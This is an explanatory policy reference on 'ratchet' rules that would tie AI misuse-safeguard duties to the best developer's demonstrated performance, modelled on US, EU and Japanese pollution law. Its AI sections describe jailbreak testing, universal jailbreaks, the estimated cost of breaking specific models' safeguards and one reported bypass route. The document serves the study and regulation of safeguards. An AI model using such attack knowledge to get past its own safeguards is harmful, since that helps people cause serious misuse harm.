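# Best-Available-Technology Rules for AI Misuse Safeguards

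## What is a best-available-technology rule, and how could one apply to AI misuse safeguards?

A best-available-technology (BAT) rule legally requires every firm to meet a standard based on what the best-performing firms have shown is achievable, usually within cost limits. When a leading firm does better, the regulator can raise the standard for the rest without a new statute. Pollution law has worked this way for decades. The same design could in principle govern misuse safeguards, which stop or hinder people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network.

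A best-available-technology rule is worth considering because no deployed safeguard stops every attack. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any developer today, and that every safeguard in the industry fails against at least some narrow attacks. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but outside testers who failed to break its model in July 2026 also called its safeguards "still imperfect".

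If every model's safeguards have some hole, a regulator that demands perfect safeguards bans every model. Something close to this may have happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of one way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that if such a narrow finding justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the models came back the next day with extra restrictions, according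 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Only Anthropic's account of the government's reasons is available, so the episode is weak evidence of what officials wanted, but the argument against demanding perfection doesn't depend on it.

In European medical-device law, an absolute duty to reduce risk remained in force but became a relative one in practice, without anyone planning it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the history of this requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible", which the European Commission once read as leaving no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they could not tell where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers eventually came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence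 that a firm had done all it could.

The opposite mistake is to require only a documented process. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies for their most capable models by March 2025, including Google DeepMind and xAI. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four leading models under the same conditions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate that an attacker with their tools would need about $58 to find a reliable way past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no reliable way past those of Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. These results show that a company can publish a safety policy and still release a model whose safeguards can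 be broken cheaply, though they don't prove that an audited process would fail too, because the 2025 policies were voluntary.

### Three ways to write the duty

A fixed performance target sets a numerical limit. A law might require, for example, that no attack from an official test set succeed on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. Developers know what the rule requires, and an inspector can run the test. But attackers improve and models become more capable, so a number that was demanding in one year may be trivial two years later. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe this as the general weakness of specific rules, which are certain and easy to enforce but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking.

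A process duty prescribes the steps a firm must take but not the result. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, contains such a duty. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would require a "large" developer (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years) to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to certify that it follows that framework. The auditor would not closely examine whether the framework is any good. Only "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would be judged on whether their practices are adequate. A process duty adapts easily because the firm can change its methods whenever it learns something, but the firm can also change them for worse reasons. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all retreated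 from safety promises or found ways round them within the past two years, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards.

A relative standard bases a developer's duty on the best performance anyone has demonstrated. Suppose that on a common test, developer A's safeguards let through 2 percent of attacks, B's let through 10 percent and C's 40 percent. The rule might give B and C a year to get down to 4 percent. If A then reaches 1 percent, the regulator can lower the limit. Such a rule is a ratchet if it tightens as practice improves and does not loosen automatically.

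The rule is attractive because a competitor has already shown what is possible, so nobody has to guess. It suits the conditions that Schuett and colleagues assume for AI, in which developers are best placed to invent safety practices and regulators are better at judging what companies do than at writing detailed rules for them. (They themselves recommended starting with broad principles and close oversight, and adding rules over time.) But the best available safeguards may not be good enough. If A's 2 percent still lets a determined group get help with a pathogen, that danger remains even when every developer complies. A relative standard brings developers up to the same level but doesn't settle whether a model should be on sale at all, so a regulator worried about the worst cases would also need some other power.

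### What the safeguards are

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Five kinds matter most here.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It needs no extra systems once the model is running, but it depends on the model recognising a request as harmful, and attackers put most of their effort into disguising their requests.

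Classifiers are separate models, or small detectors inside the main one, that flag harmful inputs or outputs. An output classifier can catch a dangerous answer even when the question looked innocent. Some classifiers read text, and others read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Timm and colleagues think activation-based classifiers are often harder to fool, though they need careful calibration.

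With account monitoring, a company looks for patterns across many conversations so that it can investigate a user and cut them off. Monitoring may miss the first harmful answer a user receives but still stop later ones. It also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, and says this has hurt it with customers.

Restricted access reserves the riskiest capabilities for people the developer has vetted. In September 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for approved partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The previous generation's two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ran on the same underlying model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back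 with New Security Guardrails*. The safety of a single model can therefore differ between the two groups of customers.

Training data filtering removes dangerous material before the model learns from it. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, classes filtering as a limit on capability because it aims to produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer can add a classifier to a model already on sale but has to wait for the next training run to apply filtering, which matters for any deadline a regulator sets.

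Developers combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. A best-available-technology rule could compare developers' full sets of safeguards by their results, or require every developer to use a particular safeguard.

### How testers score them

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. Most jailbreaks work for only one request or a few. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker, who can reuse it at every step of a project.

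The cutoff for calling an attack universal is a matter of convention. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known techniques, and screened them in stages. They tested the remaining attacks on 72 harmful requests in each of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 percent) in one field.

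The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a given test that get past the safeguards, so it depends on which attacks the test uses. Of the 1,500 attacks, a computer assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the 500 handmade ones proved universal in at least one field. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Each model had the same safeguards in both cases, and only the skill behind the attacks differed. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is encouraging for a relative standard, but an absolute rate means little without knowing how skilled the attackers were.

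A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a rule that counted only successful attacks would push every developer towards refusing more legitimate requests, including those from biologists. The rule should therefore also count the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block. Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, ranks models on a test called FORTRESS with one score for harmful answers and another for refusing benign requests, and lower is better on both. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate, and Anthropic says many of Fable 5's users have complained that its safeguards are too broad.

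### Six choices for any ratchet

In the earlier example of invented developers, A was at 2 percent, B at 10 and C at 40. Before the regulator can impose a duty on B and C based on A's result, somebody has to settle six questions.

1. The measure. It could be the attack success rate, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, or the plain presence of a technique such as an output classifier. Whichever it is, it probably needs a cap on false refusals beside it.
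2. The reference level, meaning the performance that the others must reach. Copying the single best firm gives 2 percent. Averaging the top two gives 6. A more cautious regulator could require only what several firms already manage. FAR.AI took that last course in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a voluntary benchmark that asks for defences which multiple developers already run in production.
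3. The feasibility test, which checks that the technique is available to other firms at a cost they can bear. A's method may be secret, or may depend on data that C does not have. Timm and colleagues say the defences behind their standard are publicly described. They also say that the strongest stacks appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and repair, so a public description may get C only part of the way.
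4. The decision-maker. A government agency could set the level, or licensed private verifiers could, or a standards body on which A, B and C all sit.
5. The lead time between the new level and the date by which firms must meet it. If it is too short, C ships something hasty that blocks half its honest users; if it is too long, C has retired the model before the duty bites.
6. What happens if the best performance later falls. Suppose someone publishes a new attack and A's rate jumps from 2 percent to 30. If the limit stays where it was, nobody complies, A included. If it follows A upwards, attackers have in effect loosened the law. An anti-backsliding rule, which forbids loosening a limit once a regulator has set it, settles the matter on paper and leaves every developer in breach.

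The rest of the reference takes up these choices, starting with how pollution regulators have made them.

### Has anyone proposed such a rule?

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for a BAT rule on AI misuse safeguards. The closest is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint for federal law meant to create "an adaptable and rising floor". It would cover developers that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and revise them on a regular cycle. If one developer demonstrated stronger measures, the regulator could require more of all covered developers in a later cycle. The regulator might relax technical requirements if safety science advanced, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below the previous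 cycle's.

That is recognisably a ratchet, with a clear decision-maker and rule on backsliding. The blueprint leaves most of the other choices open, with no common measure of safeguard strength, no formula for turning a leader's result into a reference level, and no stated lead time. It goes further than a BAT rule would, because the regulator would consider what firms have already achieved when setting the floor but could demand something no developer has yet done. It also covers much more than misuse, including the risk that an AI system escapes human control.

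FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has roughly the opposite gaps. It includes a test and bases its reference level on what peer developers already do, but it has no legal force or deadlines. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could write the standard into public procurement, which would give it some force.

A third source, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls for developers to specify how they will strengthen their safeguards as their models become more useful for biological harm. A firm's duties would also rise under this approach, but in response to the growing danger of its own model rather than a competitor's better defence, as under a BAT rule. None of the three sources fully explains how one firm's advance would bind the others. A BAT rule for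 AI safeguards therefore has to be assembled from pollution law, AI rules such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and developers' own policies.

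## How do environmental regulators turn the best performer into a legal limit?

Four long-running systems turn the performance of leading firms into a duty for everyone else: two American laws on water and air pollution, the European Union's law on industrial emissions, and a Japanese programme for energy-efficient products. They have quite different answers to the six choices that any ratchet requires, from the measure to the rule on backsliding. American water law gives the regulator a list of factors to weigh, while the air law gives it a formula. The EU relies on a negotiation among experts, and Japan starts from the best product on the market.

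### The Clean Water Act: judgment within a list of factors

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bans industrial plants from discharging pollutants into US waters without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for each industry, and state and federal officials write those limits into each plant's permit. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency first gathers information on an industry's practices, wastewater, treatment options and finances. It then identifies the best technology the industry can afford and sets numerical limits based on that technology's performance. Plants must meet these limits but don't have to use the technology behind them.

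A mill on a wide, clean river gets the same national limits as a mill on a small, dirty one, although a permit can add stricter terms where local water quality requires them. EPA therefore doesn't have to trace harm to a particular plant before it acts, which is a large part of the appeal of this kind of rule.

Congress set two levels of stringency for existing plants. The first, which plants had to meet by July 1977, is the "best practicable control technology currently available". EPA traditionally sets this level at the average of the best performances among plants of various ages, sizes and processes, and weighs the total cost against the benefit of the reduction. The second, the "best available technology economically achievable", is stricter and applies to toxic pollutants and to others outside a short list of conventional ones such as oil and grease. In setting it, the U.S. Code requires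 EPA to consider cost, the age of equipment, the production process, engineering problems and side effects such as energy use, but does not require it to compare the cost with the benefits. EPA usually looks at how compliance would affect the finances of the industry as a whole, so a limit can be acceptable even if it would ruin a few weak plants.

A single plant can set the stricter level, because EPA looks to the best-run plant rather than the average one. The preamble to its 2024 rule for power plants, *Supplemental Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Steam Electric Power Generating*, quotes an appeals court's description of such a plant as "the pilot plant which acts as a beacon to show what is possible." EPA can also borrow a technique from another industry, a foreign plant or a laboratory-scale trial. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that a technology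 can count as available "even if it is not in use at all". Under the water rule, EPA can therefore demand more than any competitor has yet done, provided that it has good evidence the technique would work.

In 2015 EPA set a limit under the stricter standard for leachate, the liquid that drains through coal-ash landfills and ponds. It equaled the limit under the older, weaker standard, which was based on settling ponds. The same court struck it down in 2019 because Congress meant the later standard to be more demanding.

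Even a good plant's discharges vary from day to day, so EPA can't use the best performer's average as the legal limit. It normally calculates a long-term average for the model technology and multiplies it by a variability factor. If the model plant averages 10 milligrams of a metal per litre and reaches two and a half times that on its worst ordinary days, the daily limit is 25 milligrams per litre. This limit is looser than the plant's typical performance, but a careless operator will still exceed it. The chemical industry challenged the statistics behind its limits and lost, according to the law reporter ELR's digest of *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*. The court let EPA average the variability factors of different plants and exclude extremely high discharges from the calculation.

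### Exceptions, deadlines and backsliding in water law

The Act deals with plants that are unlike the model plant one at a time, through a variance for "fundamentally different factors" set out in the U.S. Code's *Effluent limitations*. The owner must apply within 180 days of the national limit's publication and show that the plant differs in a factor, other than cost, that EPA considered when it wrote the limit. The application must rest on information the owner gave EPA while the agency was writing the rule, or had no reasonable chance to give then. Any alternative limit may be only as loose as the difference justifies, and the plant must obey the national limit while it waits for an answer. These conditions make it hard for firms to use the variance as a general way to avoid the limit, and they give firms a reason to disclose their difficulties early.

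The Act also lets a permit authority extend a plant's deadline by up to two years if the plant installs an innovative system that should cut pollution significantly further than the rule requires, or meet the rule at significantly lower cost. The system must also have the potential to be used across the industry.

Congress gave ordinary plants at most three years to comply after a limit was published, with a final deadline of March 31, 1989. EPA's later rules have often allowed longer. Its 2015 rule gave most power plants until the end of 2023 at the latest. The 2024 rule set a final deadline of December 31, 2029 for several kinds of wastewater. EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Steam Electric Power Generating Point* (2025) moved that deadline to the end of 2034 without changing the technology the limits are based on.

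EPA must review the limits at least every five years and the national guidelines behind them every year, and it publishes a plan for this work every two years. It is required to revise them only "if appropriate", so a review need not lead to a stricter limit.

Where no national guideline exists, the official writing a permit sets a limit by professional judgment. If EPA later publishes a weaker guideline, the anti-backsliding rule in section 402 of the Act generally forbids the official to loosen the permit to match. Congress added exceptions for plants that have changed substantially, for new information, for technical mistakes and for events beyond the plant's control that have no reasonably available remedy. Another exception covers a plant that installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still missed its limit. Its new permit can be loosened to the level the plant achieved,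 but can't be weaker than the national guideline in force.

EPA can still loosen the guideline itself. In 2020 the agency changed the technology on which it based one set of power-plant limits, which relaxed the limit for selenium and tightened those for mercury and nitrogen.

### The Clean Air Act: a formula for the floor

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury and hydrochloric acid. Until 1990, EPA had to set limits on these pollutants by judging how much pollution was safe. This proved difficult, and Congress replaced it with an approach based on what polluters can achieve. EPA now first calculates a minimum stringency, called the floor, and then decides whether to go further. It considers cost only in the second step.

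The U.S. Code (2014) sets the formula. For existing sources (plants or pieces of equipment that emit pollutants), the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. If the category has fewer than 30 sources, EPA uses the average of the best five. A new source must match the best-controlled similar source.

In a hypothetical category of 50 kilns, the cleanest 12 percent would be six kilns. If those six emit 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 units of a pollutant, their mean is 5, so the floor for existing kilns starts at 5 units. The floor for new kilns starts at 3 units, the level of the best performer.

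In a memo on chemical manufacturing, EPA interprets "average" as any reasonable measure of the centre of the data, including the median, which would be 4.5 in this example. The ranking covers only sources for which EPA has emissions data. The agency collects these data partly through questionnaires, according to EPA's (2015) report on its air toxics programme. If EPA had data on only 25 of the 50 kilns, the average would cover three kilns instead of six, and those might not be the best three in the country.

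The formula also excludes from the average for existing sources any source that only recently reached the "lowest achievable emission rate", a very strict level that the Act requires of new plants in polluted areas. The exclusion applies if the source first reached this rate within 18 months before the new standard is proposed or 30 months before it is made final, whichever is later. A firm that has just reached the rate therefore doesn't immediately raise the floor for its competitors.

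### Allowing for a good plant's bad days

Under section 112 EPA handles variation with a statistic called the upper prediction limit. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, explains in ALL4's *4 The record articles* that EPA uses it to estimate the emissions level that the best sources would be expected to meet 99 percent of the time. For data that follow a bell curve, the calculation is:

limit = mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

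Here n is the number of test results EPA has, s is their standard deviation, and m is the number of test runs an inspector will average when checking compliance. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and grows as n shrinks, because a few tests are weak evidence of how bad results can get.

Suppose EPA has three test results from each of the six cleanest kilns, and the 18 results have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If inspectors also average three runs, t is about 2.57 and the limit for existing kilns is roughly 8.2. For new kilns, EPA uses only the three results from the cleanest kiln. Suppose those have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With so few results, t rises to about 6.97 and the limit is roughly 9.8, which is looser than the limit for existing kilns even though it is based on the cleanest one.

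NACAA (2012), an association of state and local air pollution agencies, checked EPA's proposed standards for industrial boilers and found that in most subcategories the floor for new boilers was less stringent than the floor for existing ones. NACAA thought EPA had estimated the best boilers' average performance to within a few percent, and attributed the problem to EPA's allowance for variability. Courts have accepted this method of allowing for variability with some unease. Midpage's digest of *Sierra Club v. EPA* lists a 2013 decision that criticised the method and a 2016 decision that upheld EPA's explanation of it, with caveats for small datasets.

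Bad data can push the result the other way. EPA (2012) records that in a 2011 rule for power plants, the agency calculated the floors for new plants from the single best test of each best performer, even when it had several tests of the same plant. One lucky test could then set the limit for every plant built afterwards. The reference level therefore depends on both how often the best performer has been tested and how well it performs.

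### The brick-kiln case

*Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) gives the clearest judicial account of what "best performing" means. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged EPA's standards for more than 500 brick kilns and more than 50 ceramics kilns. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules, threw out all of the standards.

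The court thought EPA had started correctly. Among large existing brick kilns, the median of the top 12 percent used wet scrubbers or certain filter systems, so EPA proposed a floor based on those devices. Brick makers objected that some kilns had no sewer to take a scrubber's wastewater and that the filters would interfere with production. EPA then removed the kilns with these devices from its ranking and based the floor on a weaker device, the dry lime adsorber, which most of the other controlled kilns used.

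The court held that the floor must reflect what the best performers actually achieve, even if some kilns can't achieve it. EPA couldn't redefine the "best" kilns as those whose performance every kiln could match. It should consider feasibility only when deciding whether to go beyond the floor.

The court also rejected the way EPA accounted for variability. To allow for bad days at the best kilns, EPA had used the emissions of the worst kiln fitted with the same device, even though operators can run the same device very differently. The court accepted that good kilns' emissions vary but saw no evidence that the worst kiln's emissions predicted the best kiln's emissions on bad days.

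EPA had also ignored the effect of clay on emissions. Some kilns emit less because the clay near them is cleaner, and EPA thought such luck shouldn't count as an achievement. The court disagreed, since nothing in the Act requires a source to have lowered its emissions on purpose. The court also rejected EPA's decision to set no limit where the best kilns in a group had no pollution control. For most of the ceramics kilns, EPA had required clean-burning fuel instead of setting a numerical limit. The Act allows such a substitute only where measuring emissions is impracticable, but EPA's only reason was that it lacked the data.

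One judge, Stephen Williams, agreed with the result but pointed out a paradox. The Act is written as if what is "achievable" will always be stricter than what the best sources have already "achieved". But a kiln with the wrong clay or no sewer may be unable to meet a floor that others have achieved, at least at a bearable cost. Williams answered that EPA can divide an industry into subcategories by class, type and size, and give each its own floor. Subcategories are therefore probably section 112's most important relief for plants that can't meet a floor, and the issue on which an industry has most to gain by arguing that its plants are special.

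EPA issued a replacement rule for kilns in 2015. Industry groups challenged the new floors and lost, while environmental groups largely won their challenges, according to ELR's *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2018).

### Review and residual risk

Existing sources normally get up to three years to comply with a section 112 standard, and a permit authority can add a year if a plant needs it to install controls. The President can also exempt a source for up to two years at a time if the technology isn't available and national security justifies the exemption.

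EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking account of new practices and technologies. In 2013, in a case about lead smelters, the D.C. Circuit held that this review doesn't require EPA to recalculate the floor. EPA therefore has to apply the 12 percent formula only once. If the whole industry improves afterwards, the limit changes only if EPA decides to revise it.

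Congress added a separate check on danger for cases where even the best performers pollute too much. Within eight years of setting a standard, EPA must consider whether the remaining pollution leaves "an ample margin of safety", and tighten the limits if it doesn't. For carcinogens, EPA must act if the most exposed person faces an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

### The EU: negotiated ranges

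The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers tens of thousands of large installations, including power stations, refineries, steelworks and big pig and poultry farms. Its standard is "best available techniques", and it defines each word. "Techniques" covers both the technology and how an operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes the plant. "Available" techniques are those developed at a scale that makes them economically and technically viable for the sector, considering their costs and advantages. They may come from outside the country if the operator can reasonably get access to them. "Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole, so a filter that cleans the air but pollutes a river may not qualify.

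An office of the European Commission in Seville applies these definitions. For each industry, the office convenes a working group of officials from member states, companies and environmental organisations. The group agrees on what to measure and collects data from operating plants, usually ones with a reputation for running well. It then argues over successive drafts of a long reference document, which describes the industry's techniques and what they achieve. Members who still disagree at the end can have their dissent recorded. A committee of member states then votes on the document's conclusions, and the Commission turns them into a legal decision.

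These conclusions usually contain ranges. For a large existing power station that burns pulverised hard coal, the 2017 conclusions give a yearly average of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of flue gas. The strict end broadly reflects what the best plants achieve with the best available techniques, and the loose end reflects what other plants achieve with those techniques under normal conditions. National or local authorities then write the permits and must set limits that keep each plant's emissions within the range. The Directive forbids these authorities to prescribe a particular technology.

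Within four years of the conclusions' publication, the authority must update the permit and the plant must comply with it. The Commission aims to revise each reference document within about eight years, though the Directive doesn't make this a firm deadline.

An authority can grant a derogation, a permit to exceed the range, where meeting it would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The high cost must result from the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics. A company's weak finances are not enough. The EU test weighs cost against benefit for a single plant, which the US water variance does not allow.

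Before 2024 an authority could choose the loose end of the range, so a plant at 149 milligrams was as lawful as one at 66. A 2024 revision requires authorities to set the strictest limit that the particular plant can achieve with the best available techniques, and the operator must assess whether it could meet the strict end of the range. Authorities must re-examine derogations every four years. The revision gives firms more time to test emerging techniques, and plants that aim for the better results those techniques promise get up to six years to comply instead of four. A new innovation centre in Seville tracks these techniques for the working groups. Member states had until July 2026 to put the revision into national law, and the new permit rules apply to existing plants only gradually.

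### Japan: the best product plus expected progress

Japan's Top Runner programme applies the idea to products instead of plants. It began in 1999 under the energy conservation law and covers about thirty kinds of goods, including cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. The economy ministry runs it with advice from committees of academics, manufacturers and consumer representatives.

A committee first divides each product into categories, because a large refrigerator can't reasonably match a small one. In each category, it finds the most efficient model on sale and estimates how much the technology is likely to improve by a target year, typically three to ten years away. The target is the best model's efficiency, adjusted for that expected progress.

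Suppose the best air conditioner in a category delivers 5 units of cooling for each unit of electricity, and the committee expects a further 10 percent improvement, so the target is 5.5. A manufacturer has to meet that target on average across everything it ships in the category in the target year, whereas an American or European limit applies to each item. If 60 percent of its sales score 6 and 40 percent score 4.75, the average is 5.5 and the company complies. This lets a firm keep selling cheap or specialised models that miss the target, as long as it sells enough that beat it.

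Top Runner is the most forward-looking of the four systems because its forecast lets the committee set a target above anything then on sale. Committees can also lower the target by excluding a product from the comparison if it relies on an unusual technology or serves a small niche. When they set the 2015 fuel-economy targets for cars, they excluded hybrids, which were the most efficient cars on the road, because few manufacturers could yet make them in volume. A US court applying the brick-kiln reasoning would probably have rejected that choice, since it redefines the best performer as one that others can match.

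Enforcement is mild. If a large manufacturer misses the target by a wide margin, the ministry can recommend improvements, then publish the company's name, and finally issue an order backed by a modest fine. The targets do not apply to smaller producers.

### The four systems side by side

All four systems set a level of performance and usually let firms choose how to meet it. Firms can use cheaper methods that achieve the same result, and the regulator doesn't have to keep updating a list of approved equipment. Section 112 also bars EPA from requiring measures that would compromise a patent or trade secret. But this approach works only where someone can measure the result. EPA notes that a numerical water limit isn't enforceable without an approved test method, and both American laws let the regulator prescribe practices when numerical limits are infeasible.

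| Design choice | US Clean Water Act | US Clean Air Act, section 112 | EU Industrial Emissions Directive | Japan's Top Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Pollutant in wastewater | Hazardous pollutant in air emissions | Mainly emissions to air and water | Energy efficiency of products |
| Reference level | Best plant, or a technique proven elsewhere, with an allowance for variation | Average of the best 12 percent (best five if under 30 sources); best similar source for new ones | Range achieved by plants using best available techniques | Best product on sale, adjusted for expected progress |
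| Feasibility test | Industry as a whole can afford it | None for the floor; cost counts only beyond it | Viable for the sector, considering costs and advantages | Committee's judgment; unusual technologies can be excluded |
| Decision-maker | EPA, then permit authorities | EPA | Expert group and Commission, then permit authorities | Economy ministry, advised by committees |
| Lead time | Three years in the statute; often longer in recent rules | Up to three years, plus one | Four years | Typically three to ten years |
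| Relief for unusual cases | Variance for fundamentally different plants, not based on cost | Subcategories; presidential exemption | Derogation for disproportionate cost | Product categories; averaging across sales |
| Review | Limits every five years, guidelines every year | Every eight years | Aim of about eight years | New target usually follows the target year |
| Loosening | Restricted for some permits; EPA can revise guidelines | EPA can revise, but not below the original floor | Possible through new conclusions | No formal ban |

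## Did these environmental rules keep tightening, and did they encourage innovation?

EPA has left most American water pollution limits unchanged for decades, although the Clean Water Act requires it to review them at least every five years. By 2022, the limits for 40 of 59 regulated industries had gone more than thirty years without an update, and 17 of those 40 industries still had limits from the 1970s, according to *Clean Water Act's Promises Half Kept at Half-Century Anniversary*, a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stronger pollution rules. The dates below come from the group's 2024 report, *How EPA is Failing Its Obligations Under the Clean Water Act*.

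| Industry | Limits first issued | Last revision, as of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber manufacturing | 1974 | Never |
| Seafood processing | 1974 | 1975 |
| Cement manufacturing | 1974 | 1977 |
| Textile mills | 1974 | 1982 |
| Petroleum refining | 1974 | 1985 |
| Fertiliser manufacturing | 1974 | 1986 |
| Organic chemicals and plastics | 1987 | 1993 |
| Leather tanning | 1982 | 1996 |
| Landfills | 2000 | Never |
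| Iron and steel | 1974 | 2005 |
| Pulp and paper | 1974 | 2007 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 1975 | 2016 |

An old limit isn't necessarily weak, because treatment may not have improved much in some industries. The ages of the limits also don't show how much cleaner a modern plant could be. But the technology has clearly improved in at least some industries. Pollution controls for cement plants have "advanced dramatically" since 1977, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *61 Groups Demand that EPA Update Industry Water Pollution Technology Standards*.

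### Revisions that stalled

EPA last revised its limits for slaughterhouses and meat processors in 2004. When the agency reviewed 2015 data on nitrogen and phosphorus discharges across industries, it picked out meat processing for closer study. In 2021 it announced it would write new limits. Environmental groups sued in December 2022 because no rule had appeared. EPA settled and agreed to propose one by December 2023 and take final action by the end of August 2025. It gathered 2,261 questionnaire responses from plants, published a proposal in January 2024 and held three hearings.

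EPA then withdrew the proposal, citing food prices, avian flu, a cattle parasite and the administration's wish to help American industry, according to its *Clean Water Act Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2025). The agency also said that treating the wastewater would create more air pollution and solid waste, and that most nitrogen and phosphorus in American waters now comes from diffuse sources rather than factory pipes. The settlement required EPA to decide by a set date but did not specify what to decide, so withdrawing the proposal satisfied it. Environmental groups filed a petition on September 15, 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *EPA Withdraws Proposed Effluent Guidelines for Meat and Poultry Processors* (2025).

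The courts have given EPA wide discretion over when to update its limits. Thirteen environmental groups sued over seven industries whose limits had gone an average of 34 years without an update, according to Grist's *Green groups sue EPA over decades-old water pollution rules*. In a 2025 case brought by Waterkeeper Alliance, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that EPA need not revise a limit "simply because it was out of date". The agency may choose the revisions it thinks will do the most good. That is sensible for an office with limited staff, but it means better technology alone doesn't oblige EPA to revise a limit.

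Limits for coal-fired power plants have changed more often, and in both directions. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA tightened them in 2015 and postponed some deadlines in 2017, a delay that the Fifth Circuit upheld in 2019. EPA rewrote the limits in 2020, tightened them again in 2024, and in December 2025 postponed the final deadline by five years. It cited slow equipment deliveries, the cost to electricity customers and rising demand for power, partly from data centres. It also plans to consider whether to reopen the 2024 limits. The American Public Power Association's *EPA Finalizes Steam ELG Deadline Extension Rule* records that some plants also received temporary relief from enforcement. After seeing these changes, a utility could reasonably have decided to wait before buying equipment.

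The air rules have had similar setbacks. In April 2025 the President used a Clean Air Act provision to exempt dozens of coal plants for two years from the tighter limits on toxic emissions that EPA had set the year before.

Europe revises its limits more steadily but slowly. The EU's 2017 conclusions on large combustion plants and its 2019 conclusions on waste incineration each replaced a reference document from 2006. The glass industry's 2001 document was not replaced until 2012. These gaps of 11 to 13 years are longer than the Commission's aim of about eight. The 2010 Directive probably caused part of the delay, because it gave the conclusions more legal force and so gave companies and governments more reason to argue over them. Plants also get time to comply, so the combustion conclusions took full effect only in 2021.

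Both timetables would be too slow for AI safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about three months after the government dispute over Fable 5, so even if every five-year review led to a new limit, many generations of models would come out between reviews.

### Where emissions and energy use did fall

Japan's Top Runner programme has the best record of meeting its targets. The economy ministry reported that the average efficiency of room air conditioners rose by about 68 percent between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the 66 percent it had expected. Refrigerators improved by about 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, against an expected 31 percent. Petrol cars improved by about 23 percent between 1995 and 2005, reaching their 2010 target five years early.

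The programme did not cause all of these gains. The ministry also reported that computers used 99 percent less energy for a given amount of computing in 2005 than in 1997, but most of that surely came from faster chips, which manufacturers worldwide were making anyway. Efficiency labels and tax breaks also pushed buyers towards better products in the same years. The refrigerator makers beat their target by so much that the committee may have set it too low. The air-conditioner result is harder to dismiss, but without a comparable country that had no such programme, nobody can say how much of the gain the programme caused.

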